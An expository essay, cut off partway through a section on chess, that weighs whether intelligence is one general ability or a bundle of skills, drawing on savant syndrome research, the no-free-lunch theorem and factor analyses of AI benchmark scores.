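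The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that natural selection produced many specialised mechanisms for reasoning, each suited to a problem our ancestors faced. Most people fail a certain logic puzzle about letters and numbers, but do much better on a similarly structured puzzle about catching someone who takes a benefit without meeting its conditions. Cosmides and Tooby saw this as evidence of a mechanism for detecting cheats, though people may find the second puzzle easier to understand.

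The mind can consist of separate modules and still show a positive manifold, the tendency of people who score well on one cognitive test to score well on others. Similarly, houses can have a general factor of quality even though their roofs, wiring and kitchens are separate.

### LeCun's case against generality

Yann LeCun, whom Hassabis accused of confusing general with universal intelligence, has since replied with three colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people are specialists who feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Walking across a cluttered room is easy for us and hard for a computer because evolution prepared us for it, while chess is the other way round. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much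 better, so LeCun and his colleagues conclude that he is good only by human standards.

They grant, for the sake of argument, that a brain with unlimited time and memory could compute anything. Real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule might give a yes-or-no verdict on something described by 40 yes-or-no facts. A typical such rule has no pattern to exploit, so writing it down would take about a trillion bits.

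Such patternless rules are evidence against universal intelligence, but general intelligence doesn't require mastering them. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Carlsen's losses to computers show that the limit of human ability in chess is low, but they are irrelevant to how many other things he could learn.

They want AI researchers to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of generality. Such a system could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, since a list of skills to test would never end.

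Adaptation speed is worth measuring because it distinguishes a system that can learn from one that only stores answers. But a system might learn languages quickly and carpentry slowly, so someone still has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each gets. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside the human range only if they are useful, and leave others to define usefulness. A system that could learn any useful task would also be very general by most people's standards, even if it then trained a separate specialist for each job.

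### No free lunch

Part of their case rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which Hassabis also accepts. A small example shows how it works. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. Suppose each has a label, 0 or 1, and a learner sees five of them:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The label always matches the first digit, so a sensible learner guesses 0 for 011, and 1 for both 110 and 111. However, there are eight ways to label those three unseen strings, and all eight are consistent with the five known labels. The learner's guesses do as follows:

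| Correct guesses | Number of labellings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8, or 1.5 out of 3. A perverse learner that guessed 1, 0 and 0 would average the same, as would one that tossed a coin. The first five labels don't affect this result, so every learner averages 1.5 across all 256 possible labellings of the eight strings.

Micah Goldblum and colleagues replied in 2023 that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Simple patterns are much more common than they would be in a uniform draw. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the first-digit rule is correct, and that otherwise all eight labellings are equally likely. The sensible learner then gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 answers right on average, and the perverse one gets only 0.75.

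Specialists do no better under the theorem either, since they also average 1.5 across all labellings. The theorem does show that every successful learner relies on assumptions about the world. These can be narrow, such as facts about how proteins fold, or broad, such as a preference for simple patterns. How well one learner can do with broad assumptions depends on how much structure real tasks share.

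Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical argument that doesn't need the theorem. Any system has limited capacity, and whatever it uses for folding laundry is unavailable for predicting protein structures, the task the specialist AlphaFold is known for. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks are related. When tasks compete for the same capacity, training on one can make a system worse at another.

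### Brittle experts

The complexity scientist David Krakauer, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence does "more with less". They use the inverse square law as an example. Someone who understands why doubling the distance from a source cuts its effect to a quarter can use the idea for gravity, electric charge and sound. They contrast this understanding with a huge collection of separate calculators, which might solve just as many problems without being intelligent.

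Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that people rarely think this way. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays strong enough to harm the healthy tissue in the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several mined roads that were unsafe for a larger force. When people read the story as part of a memory task and weren't told it was relevant, only 3 of 15 found the solution. In a similar version, 35 to 43 per cent succeeded. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone in one experiment solved the problem, and 76 per cent in another found a complete or partial solution.

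Sometimes a hint isn't enough to help people apply a method to a new problem. In a later study, students learned a method for working out how many plants to buy for a garden, and then needed the same method for arranging a marching band. Only 50 to 68 per cent could do this, even when the researchers told them which numbers in the two problems matched.

Experts also have trouble outside familiar cases. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they did on a surgical simulator. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Expertise can even get in the way. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt than weaker players did.

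Kilov concludes that most expertise consists of a vast number of learned patterns, each useful in a narrow range of cases. Experts look flexible because they have seen so many cases before. Kilov argues that if we call such people intelligent, we should say the same of an "archipelago of experts", an AI made of millions of specialised modules with little connecting them.

Even the rare scientist who finds several unifying ideas may owe a lot to luck. Kilov compares such scientists to the winners of a coin-tossing contest and says that if 10,000 people each tossed a coin 20 times, about ten would get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens the argument.

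The evidence for brittle expertise is good, although some of the transfer experiments were very small. But it mostly concerns what people have learned, and general intelligence also includes the ability to learn. A surgeon whose skill doesn't carry over to a new operation can usually train for that operation, and can also learn Spanish. Perhaps a single general ability to learn produces all these narrow skills. The tumour experiment also partly supports Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, because most people could apply the general's strategy to the medical problem once someone pointed out the analogy, even though they had trouble noticing it themselves.

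A collection of specialised modules could still count as generally intelligent if it covered enough kinds of task. Whether the system could build its own module for a new kind of task matters more. If it could, it would have a general ability to learn, but if engineers had to add the module, it would be closer to a version of Deep Blue that played many more games.

### Why there may be no single scale

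If intelligence is a bundle of skills, it isn't obvious how to judge whether one system is more intelligent than another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any overall score depends on arbitrary choices about how to divide up tasks and how much each should count. One reasonable model might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable model would give it a very different score.

Suppose a person and an AI have these marks out of 100:

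| | Conversation | Arithmetic | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| AI | 80 | 100 | 10 |

The person and the AI both average 63.3, but dividing the tasks differently can put either one ahead without any change in their abilities. If we count grasping and carrying as separate tasks, each with the original mark, the person averages 70 and the AI 50. If we instead split arithmetic into addition and multiplication in the same way, the AI averages 72.5 and the person 55.

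Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it unprincipled to settle the weights by using human beings as the standard. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, so apes could just as well be the standard. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't favour any species, but its weights are also open to dispute.

If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it ranks higher however we weight the skills. In most interesting comparisons, including almost any between a person and a machine, each is better at something, so the ranking depends on the weights.

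Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker when they extend it to people. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different human abilities correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold. When abilities correlate strongly, reasonable ways of weighting them produce similar rankings, which is why different test batteries yielded almost the same g. A single scale can therefore be a useful, if rough, way to compare people. It is much less useful for comparing a person with an octopus or a chatbot, because their abilities need not correlate in the same way.

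## What people with savant syndrome show

Damage to an adult brain can destroy one ability and spare another. In savant syndrome, the unevenness usually appears in childhood, when one skill develops far beyond the rest. To judge whether the mind is a collection of separate skills, we need to know how far one ability can develop while the others remain weak, and how much it still depends on them.

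### How common savant skills are

The usual estimate is that one in ten autistic people has a savant skill. According to Treffert's *The savant syndrome* (2009), this figure comes from a 1978 survey by the psychologist Bernard Rimland, in which parents reported special abilities in 531 of 5,400 autistic children. Beate Hermelin, a psychologist who studied savants for 20 years, thought the true figure might be as low as one or two in 200.

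Later studies have mostly found higher rates, partly because they used different definitions. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* compares three of them, by Howlin and colleagues, Bennett and Heaton, and Jones and colleagues. The table shows these three alongside Rimland's survey.

| Researchers | Autistic people studied | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
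| Rimland | 5,400 children | Special abilities, according to parents | 10% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 137, aged 11 to 55 | A skill above both the person's general level and the general population's, or an exceptional result on part of an IQ test | 28.5% |
| Bennett and Heaton | 125, aged 3 to 20 | A skill outstanding for the person's level of functioning, according to parents | 42% |
| Jones and colleagues | 100 teenagers | Reading or number skills far above the person's own general ability | 73% |

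Jones and colleagues compared teenagers only with themselves, so average reading could count as a strength if everything else was weak. Howlin and colleagues used a definition closer to what most people mean by a savant. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020) found a similar rate in a much larger group, with parents reporting at least one savant skill in 712 of 2,744 autistic children (26 per cent). But parents are not neutral judges, and *Brain development of a school-aged boy with autism spectrum condition*, a 2024 case report, still describes robust population data as lacking.

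The rates are far lower among people with intellectual disabilities in general. Treffert cites one survey of institutions that found about one savant per 2,000 residents and another of 583 facilities that found 1.4 per 1,000.

Most savant skills are also fairly modest. Treffert calls the most common kind "splinter skills", such as memorising licence plates or the sounds of vacuum-cleaner motors. A prodigious savant has a skill that would be spectacular in anyone, and Treffert thought probably fewer than 100 such people were alive. Nearly all the famous cases come from this group.

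### Kim Peek

Kim Peek inspired the main character of the film *Rain Man*, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Tonight I saw a miracle*. By Treffert's account, Peek had memorised more than 6,000 books and had encyclopedic knowledge of 14 subjects, including history, geography and sport. He had also memorised the maps in telephone books and could give street-by-street directions around American cities. He read extremely fast, scanning the left page with one eye and the right with the other. Brain scans showed that he had no corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that normally joins the two halves of the brain.

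Peek could not button his clothes or manage daily chores, and his father looked after him. He had great difficulty with abstract ideas. Treffert and the psychiatrist Daniel Christensen reported in 2005 that his overall IQ was 87, but his scores on individual parts of the test varied from superior to well within the range of intellectual disability.

This makes Peek an awkward example of narrowness. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, he knew something about almost everything but had trouble using it. The accounts of his feats also call for some caution, because Treffert's source for them is a book that Peek's father co-wrote, and nobody could have checked Peek's memory of 6,000 books.

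### George and Charles

George and Charles were identical twins with measured IQs of about 60 to 70 who could name the day of the week for dates thousands of years away. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, who met them, wrote that they could not reliably add or subtract. Yet Horwitz, Deming and Winter (1969), in *A Further Account of the Idiots Savants*, explained the twins' range of dates by one arithmetic step, subtracting multiples of 400 from the year.

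The calendar is regular enough to make this believable. An ordinary year lasts 52 weeks and one day, so each date moves on by one weekday a year, plus one more whenever a 29 February has come in between. For 4 July 1976, start with the day of the month, 4. Add 6 for July, because the 181 days before July in an ordinary year make 25 weeks and 6 days. Then add 76 for the years since 1900 and 19 for the leap days in them:

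$$4+6+76+19=105=7\times15$$

The count starts from Sunday 31 December 1899. Dividing 105 by 7 leaves no remainder, so 4 July 1976 was also a Sunday. A remainder of 1 would have meant Monday. Anyone who learns the twelve month numbers, and remembers to subtract 1 for January and February of a leap year, can work out the weekday of any date from 1900 to 1999.

The longer cycles follow from the same rule. Twenty-eight years normally contain seven leap days, and 28 + 7 is 35, or five weeks, so the calendar repeats. Any 400 years contain 97 leap days, and 400 + 97 is 497, or 71 weeks, so the calendar always repeats. So 4 July 5976 will also be a Sunday, and a person who knows four centuries of calendars effectively knows them all.

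George and Charles may have used a different procedure, and few calendar savants can explain how they do it. But the example shows that a skill that looks almost supernatural can require only a few numbers and one short sum.

### Christopher

Most savant skills are far from everyday thought, but Christopher, a savant born in 1962, had a gift for language. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described him in *The Mind of a Savant* (1995). He had brain damage and lived in sheltered housing because he could not look after himself. He could read, write, speak or understand between 15 and 20 languages, some much better than others. Before an appearance on Dutch television, he was given a couple of days with a Dutch grammar and dictionary, and he learned enough to hold a conversation.

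He mostly scored between 40 and 76 on nonverbal intelligence tests, but around or above average on verbal ones. He failed a test that most children pass by about age six or seven, which requires understanding that spreading out a row of beads does not increase the number of beads.

Smith and Tsimpli saw Christopher as evidence that language is partly separate from general intelligence, much as Fodor's theory of modules would predict. Their own results complicate this view. Christopher was superb at vocabulary and word endings, but his sentences in other languages tended to follow English word order. He often translated word by word without noticing that the result made no sense.

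They also taught him an invented language, Epun, with some rules unlike those of any human language. Under one rule, an ending added to the third word of a sentence marked emphasis, whatever that word was. Christopher never worked this rule out. The volunteers who learned Epun for comparison didn't either, although Smith and Tsimpli had expected ordinary reasoning to help them.

Four-year-olds speak their first language fluently but fail the bead test, so fluent grammar evidently doesn't need much of the reasoning that test measures. Christopher shows that this gap between language and reasoning can persist into adulthood, even as a person keeps learning new words and endings. He is weaker evidence that someone could *use* a language brilliantly, as in an argument or a novel, without the other abilities.

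### Calculation or memory

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether calendar savants calculate or remember. In 1983, O'Connor and Hermelin (1984, *Idiot savant calendrical calculators*) tested eight of them on dates between 1963 and 1993. They were quickest on dates in the current year, and slower and less accurate on dates further in the past or future. O'Connor and Hermelin concluded that memory alone could not explain the performance. The slowdown fits calculation, but it could also occur because people have had more practice with the years around them.

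Richard Cowan and Chris Frith tried to separate these explanations in 2009 by scanning the brains of two autistic savants. Questions about dates activated parts of the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, that are also active in mental arithmetic. More distant dates activated them more. One of the two savants moved too much during the arithmetic task for the scans to be usable, so the direct comparison between dates and arithmetic is based on one person. An earlier scan of another savant had found activity in circuits typical of memory.

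Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012), in *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, showed eight savants lists of dates, told them not to work out the weekdays, and asked them to recall the lists after a minute of conversation. The savants remembered an average of 5.9 dates out of 8 when all the dates fell on the same weekday, but only 3.9 when the weekdays differed. Dates 28 years apart were also easier to remember (6.3 out of 8) than dates 11 or 17 years apart (about 4). But it made no difference whether the dates were all Easter Sundays, which depend on the moon and do not follow the calendar's cycles.

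So these savants' memories were organised by the rules of the calendar, including rules they could not state. Other studies that Heavey and colleagues cite found that calendar savants remembered words no better than other people did.

Individuals also seem to differ. *Calendar calculating savants with autism* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a small experiment in which three autistic savants did better than three non-autistic calculators on past dates but no better on future ones, as we would expect if the savants had memorised more past dates. FC, the autistic man in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, got 90 per cent right for both past and future dates. Most savants probably remember some dates and work out others.

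### Whether the skill depends on IQ

If a savant skill were wholly separate from the rest of the mind, a savant's IQ should make no difference to it. O'Connor and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Calendrical calculation and intelligence* with ten calendar savants whose IQs ranged from 50 to 97. Those with higher IQs were more accurate and knew more of the calendar's regularities, though the sample was small. O'Connor and Hermelin's earlier study had found no link between IQ and speed, but they said their sample of eight was too small to rule one out.

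Even so, a person with an IQ of 50 who can do this at all has a skill that very few graduates have. General ability seems to affect how good a calendar savant becomes much more than whether someone becomes one.

Autistic researchers have questioned the IQ scores. In a 2007 study, Michelle Dawson, who is autistic, and her colleagues gave 38 autistic children two intelligence tests. The children scored on average 30 percentile points higher on Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, than on the Wechsler test, which depends more on speech and on knowledge picked up from other people. Non-autistic children showed no such gap. If the Wechsler test underestimates autistic people, some of the contrast between a savant's exceptional skill and their other abilities comes from the test. The contrast would largely remain for Peek and Christopher, who needed help with everyday life.

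Dawson also objects to treating autistic people's strengths as symptoms, and the literature gives her some grounds. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* attributes savants' calendar skill to "obsessive preoccupation", but says the skill is rare in other people because they lack interest and motivation. Its examples of non-savants with the skill include the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway, whose interest in numbers would not usually be called obsessive.

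### Why the skills develop

Some theories trace savant skills to perception. Many autistic people notice details that others miss, and someone who attends to details and looks for rules may discover patterns in calendars or music without being taught. But O'Connor and colleagues found that their calendar savants had only average scores on a block-building test where an eye for detail usually helps.

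Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, compared 44 autistic adults who said they had a savant skill with 36 autistic adults who did not, and 31 non-autistic adults. The savants reported more sensitivity to sights and sounds, a stronger drive to analyse systems, and more need to get things "just right" than the other autistic group. The two groups did not clearly differ in attention to detail. Volunteers then learned some calendar rules for 2015 in about half an hour. The 13 savants among them were no more accurate than anyone else, though a knack for patterns should have given them a head start. (These were mostly people without intellectual disabilities, who judged their own talents, so the results may not apply to someone like Peek.)

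Intense practice explains this result more easily. If savants start level with everyone else, their advantage may come from thousands of hours that others would not spend on calendars. Parents in *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do* (2025) describe children with intense or exclusive interests of this kind. Mathematicians can also acquire the skill. Tes, the British education magazine, reported that a professor whom Cowan tested matched the best of six savants on dates as far off as the year 820,000. It also reported that he struggled to list years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday, which the abler savants could list easily.

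Cowan himself doubted that practice was enough. He had followed two boys, aged five and six, who had already noticed regularities in the calendar for themselves. Practice and talent are hard to separate here because children tend to spend time on what they find easy and rewarding.

One bold theory is that everyone has savant skills but most people cannot access them. Allan Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, argues that the brain normally keeps raw information out of consciousness and passes on only finished interpretations, such as "a face" in place of lines and shadows. He proposes that this inhibition fails in savants. Cases of people who acquire skills late give the theory some support. Treffert (2014) describes 12 people who developed artistic or musical skills along with a form of dementia, and an eight-year-old who became a calendar calculator after surgeons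 removed the left half of the child's brain.

Snyder's team also tried to produce savant skills in healthy volunteers by using magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the left temporal lobe. In a 2003 experiment with 11 men, four began to draw differently and two became better at proofreading. In 2006, 10 of 12 people guessed the number of dots on a screen more accurately just after the pulses. The samples were very small, a change in drawing style is not necessarily an improvement, and nobody came close to the abilities of a prodigious savant.

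Even if the results are real, a calendar savant still has to learn facts such as the number of days in April, so lifting an inhibition could at most make the learning easier or more absorbing. Practice is the best supported of the three explanations, but it doesn't explain why a few children want to practise so much and gain so much from it.

### Copying and creating

Treffert used to think that savants could copy but were not very creative. After following some of them for nearly 30 years, he changed his mind. At 14, the pianist Leslie Lemke played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto after hearing it once. He later began to improvise on what he heard, and eventually composed songs. The Japanese composer Hikari Oe has released two popular CDs with 40 original pieces. Stephen Wiltshire is famous for a detailed drawing of Rome, which he made in three days after a 45-minute helicopter ride, but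 he also draws scenes he has invented.

Studies of less famous savants have found more limited creativity. In 1995 the psychologist Robyn Young studied 51 savants in several countries and found their skills rigid, rule-bound and lacking important parts of creativity. Only 12 of them were prodigious, and Treffert saw the progression to creativity mainly in prodigious savants, so both may be right about the people they studied. In 2012 Linda Pring and colleagues gave standard creativity tests to nine savant artists. Art students had more ideas, and more original ones, than the savants, but the savants elaborated their drawings more than other autistic people did.

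Creativity may also depend on how the rest of the mind develops. Pring describes Nadia, an autistic girl who had no language but could draw astonishingly well at three and a half. She lost the skill after she started school, and people feared that savants had to give up their talent to learn to speak. Treffert found that such losses are rare, and that encouraging the talent often improves language and social skills.

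Copying and creating also differ less than they seem to. Heavey and colleagues note that musical savants remember conventional tonal music better than atonal music, so they use its rules even when they copy. The autistic writer Daniel Tammet, who once recited more than 22,000 digits of pi, argues that people exaggerate the difference between savants and everyone else, and that savants' abilities come from imagination and rich associations rather than from working like a computer. That may be truer of Tammet, who writes books, than of many other savants. Still, Lemke and Oe composed new music despite severe disabilities, working in familiar styles as most trained composers do.

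### How much this supports the bundle view

Striking cases are weaker evidence against a single general ability than they appear. If two abilities correlated at 0.5 because of one common factor, and scores followed the usual bell curve, about three people in a million would still be in the top 2.3 per cent for one ability and the bottom 2.3 per cent for the other. In a country of 60 million, that is nearly 200 people, more than enough to account for the published cases. The literature also favours striking cases, because researchers rarely publish studies of people with an intellectual disability who play the piano fairly well.

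But chance does not seem to fully explain savant skills. Among people in the bottom 2.3 per cent, this model predicts that about one in 7,000 would be in the top group for the other ability. The surveys of institutions found savant rates of one in 2,000 and about one in 700, and the rates in autism are far higher. The definitions are too loose for an exact comparison, but savant skills are probably more common than a single factor and chance would produce. Something about these people's development lets one skill grow far beyond the others, as the bundle view would lead us to expect.

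However, the skill never develops in isolation. A calendar savant with an IQ of 50 can still see, follow a question, remember yesterday and learn from experience, and all of these depend on a human brain that does thousands of other things. Savants therefore show that an extraordinary skill doesn't require *average* general ability, but they can't show that it could exist without any. This distinction matters for savant-like artificial systems, which have no such brain.

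Savant skills also fall within an oddly narrow range. Nearly all savants excel at music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, or mechanical and spatial tasks. A child can practise most of these alone, and they are full of regular patterns. Treffert's main categories don't include diplomacy, trial law or experimental science, which require many kinds of knowledge at once and have rules that keep changing. If every ability were equally separable, we would expect a few savants in these fields too.

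## What AI test scores and contests with specialists show

Unlike savants, AI models have skills without having a human brain. Researchers can also give hundreds of models the same tests and look for a general factor in their scores, as they do with people.

### One factor in the scores

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took their models from a public leaderboard. They cut the list from 3,862 entries to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. The 12 tests were all written and covered subjects such as common sense, arithmetic, history, law and medicine. In one common-sense question, a dog is running around to avoid a bath, and the model has to pick the most likely next event from four options.

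All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and one factor explained 66 per cent of the variance. Some of the difference comes from test length. Longer tests measure more precisely, and a language model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions where a person might manage 50. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63.

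The highest correlations were between fields of knowledge. Scores on law, business ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on medicine and health. Few lawyers could pass a medical exam, because each subject takes a person years to learn. A language model learns both from the same huge collection of text, and a model that learns more from that text will score higher on both.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", partly because none of the tests measured spatial ability. They also left open whether the higher-scoring AI models reason better or have just learned more. The 66 per cent figure makes the result look simpler than it was. They had expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, as in Carroll's hierarchy, but that structure failed, and a single factor alone also fitted the data poorly.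 The structure that fitted had a general factor, a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between similar tests.

Later studies found even stronger factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Krakauer had complete scores for only 19 models, on tests of general knowledge, programming, graduate-level science and two levels of mathematics.

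| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Krakauer's method tends to give higher figures than the other two, so the 90 per cent is not strictly comparable. Still, all three figures are well above the roughly 40 per cent typical of people.

### Why the scores rise together

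Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose two companies each release a model in two different years:

| | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, first year | 20 | 30 |
| Company B, first year | 30 | 20 |
| Company A, second year | 60 | 70 |
| Company B, second year | 70 | 60 |

In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. But the correlation across all four models is 0.88, because scores in both subjects rose by 40 points between the two years.

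Krakauer removed this effect by predicting each model's scores from its release date and analysing only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. One component then explained 77 per cent of the variance, down from 90, so the general improvement over time inflates the factor but doesn't account for most of it.

Two other problems are harder to correct for. Models from different companies train on much of the same internet text, which may be why they have strengths in common. And unlike the schoolboys Spearman studied, the models are built by competing companies, which prepare them for the tests the public will judge them by. A company that spends more on this preparation will tend to do better on all of those tests.

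Ilić and Gignac also found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at 19 reasoning tasks and subtracted the score predicted by each model's size from its actual score. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained.

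Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then added model size to the analysis and corrected for the compression of scores at both ends, which occurs because guessing gets some answers right and no score can exceed 100 per cent. The single factor split into three large ones, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. However, the correction alone gave almost the same result (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the split can't be attributed to size. The number of factors depends on how the scores are scaled, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to count a model's capacities.

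### Is the factor breaking up?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI has already peaked. A single component explained 92 per cent of the variance in scores on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The figure fell to 80 per cent among seven models from the following six months, and to 64 per cent among four models released after that. In Krakauer's view, companies at first all built bigger models, then began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, programming and the use of tools.

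The 64 per cent figure is very weak evidence, because four models and four tests are too few to distinguish a real second factor from chance, as Krakauer accepts. The fall from 92 to 77 per cent is slightly stronger evidence, since it comes from five tests with seven models in each period. But it may have happened because newer models get close to full marks on the older tests. That leaves few differences in scores to correlate, so the correlations would fall even if the models had not specialised at all.

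Krakauer also subtracts the general component from the scores on the five tests. The ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven of them are negative. Krakauer concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. The five tests depend almost equally on the general component, so a model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

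Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and simple arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairings look rather like the broad abilities that psychologists place beneath g, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Ten models on basic tasks

Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that standard tests miss more basic abilities, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. They gave the adapted tests to only ten models, all released in 2025, not to the 156 models in their factor analysis.

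In one test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a list of them, so most of their errors came from forgetting. The models always had the list, but they had trouble using the information they were given. When they saw the boxes only as pictures, their scores ranged from 0 to 1. Adding text that contained no new information about the state of the game raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

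The models also did better with text than with images on pattern puzzles, in which the player completes a grid. People did worse with text, and nine volunteers got about 44 per cent of the text puzzles right, compared with 81 per cent for people in an earlier study who had puzzles made of shapes. The models came closest to people on a card-sorting test, in which the rule for matching cards changes without warning and the player has to work out the new one.

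Models' overall scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but their scores on the picture puzzles hardly correlated with those averages (0.09). Both figures are imprecise because there were so few models, but a general factor in written tests evidently doesn't necessarily extend to pictures.

### Easy questions that strong models miss

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in much newer models. Their exam, which Google released in November 2026, consists of questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

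The researchers wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Of these, they kept only the ones that at least three out of four people could answer. Each remaining question has three variants, which change details such as names or layout but require the same ability. This makes 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single attempt but averaged 86 per cent on this stricter measure. The table shows four of the models. Its last column is the single-attempt score raised to the power of 16, which is the score we would expect on the stricter measure if errors were independent.

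| Model | One attempt | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The models did far better than the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions, some of which they get wrong every time. But failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, yet the models got the other three versions wrong only 11 times in 324 attempts. The models plainly had the ability the family was meant to test, but something about the picture or phrasing in one version made most of them fail, including models from rival companies.

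About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, usually by miscounting or misjudging a position or direction. Another 8 per cent came from answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, as when a model gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Human experts make the same kind of mistake when they apply a well-practised pattern to a case it doesn't fit.

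Extra reasoning before answering helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more with some kinds of question than others. Its score on the 16-answer measure rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on questions about images. If one capacity limited performance on both kinds, we would expect the extra reasoning to help with both.

People answered 91 per cent of the original questions in the final exam correctly, less than the best models, so none of this shows that people are more reliable. They worked without calculators and answered each question once, so nobody knows how many of them would have got 16 out of 16. The exam also exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its writers picked questions that models had got wrong.

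The comparison is more useful for showing where people and models go wrong. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Some of the models' weakest results were on counting objects and reading words in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

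This reversal makes generality hard to measure. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want researchers to stop looking for a hidden trait called intelligence and to measure how broadly a model performs. They borrow a method from the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, which orders tasks by difficulty. If ψ(h) is a system's success rate at difficulty h, its generality is 1/S, where

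$$S^2=\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks, weighted by the system's success. Of two systems with equal overall success, one that can do everything up to some level has a smaller S than one whose successes are scattered between easy and hard tasks.

Used as a single score, this formula can rate a more capable system as less general. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets 0.11, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 20 gets 0.04. The formula therefore makes sense only for comparing systems of about equal ability. It also requires a single scale of difficulty, and Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that people and models would need different ones. Each group's successes look scattered on a scale based on what the other finds hard.

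### Chess

Tests like these compare general models with one another or with people. Contests with specialised systems test whether a general model can match one built for a single task.

In chess, the specialists win easily. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, and computer rating lists put Stockfish, the leading chess engine, at around 3600. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, the standard rating formula would give Carlsen

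$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(3600-2882)/400}}\approx 0.016$$

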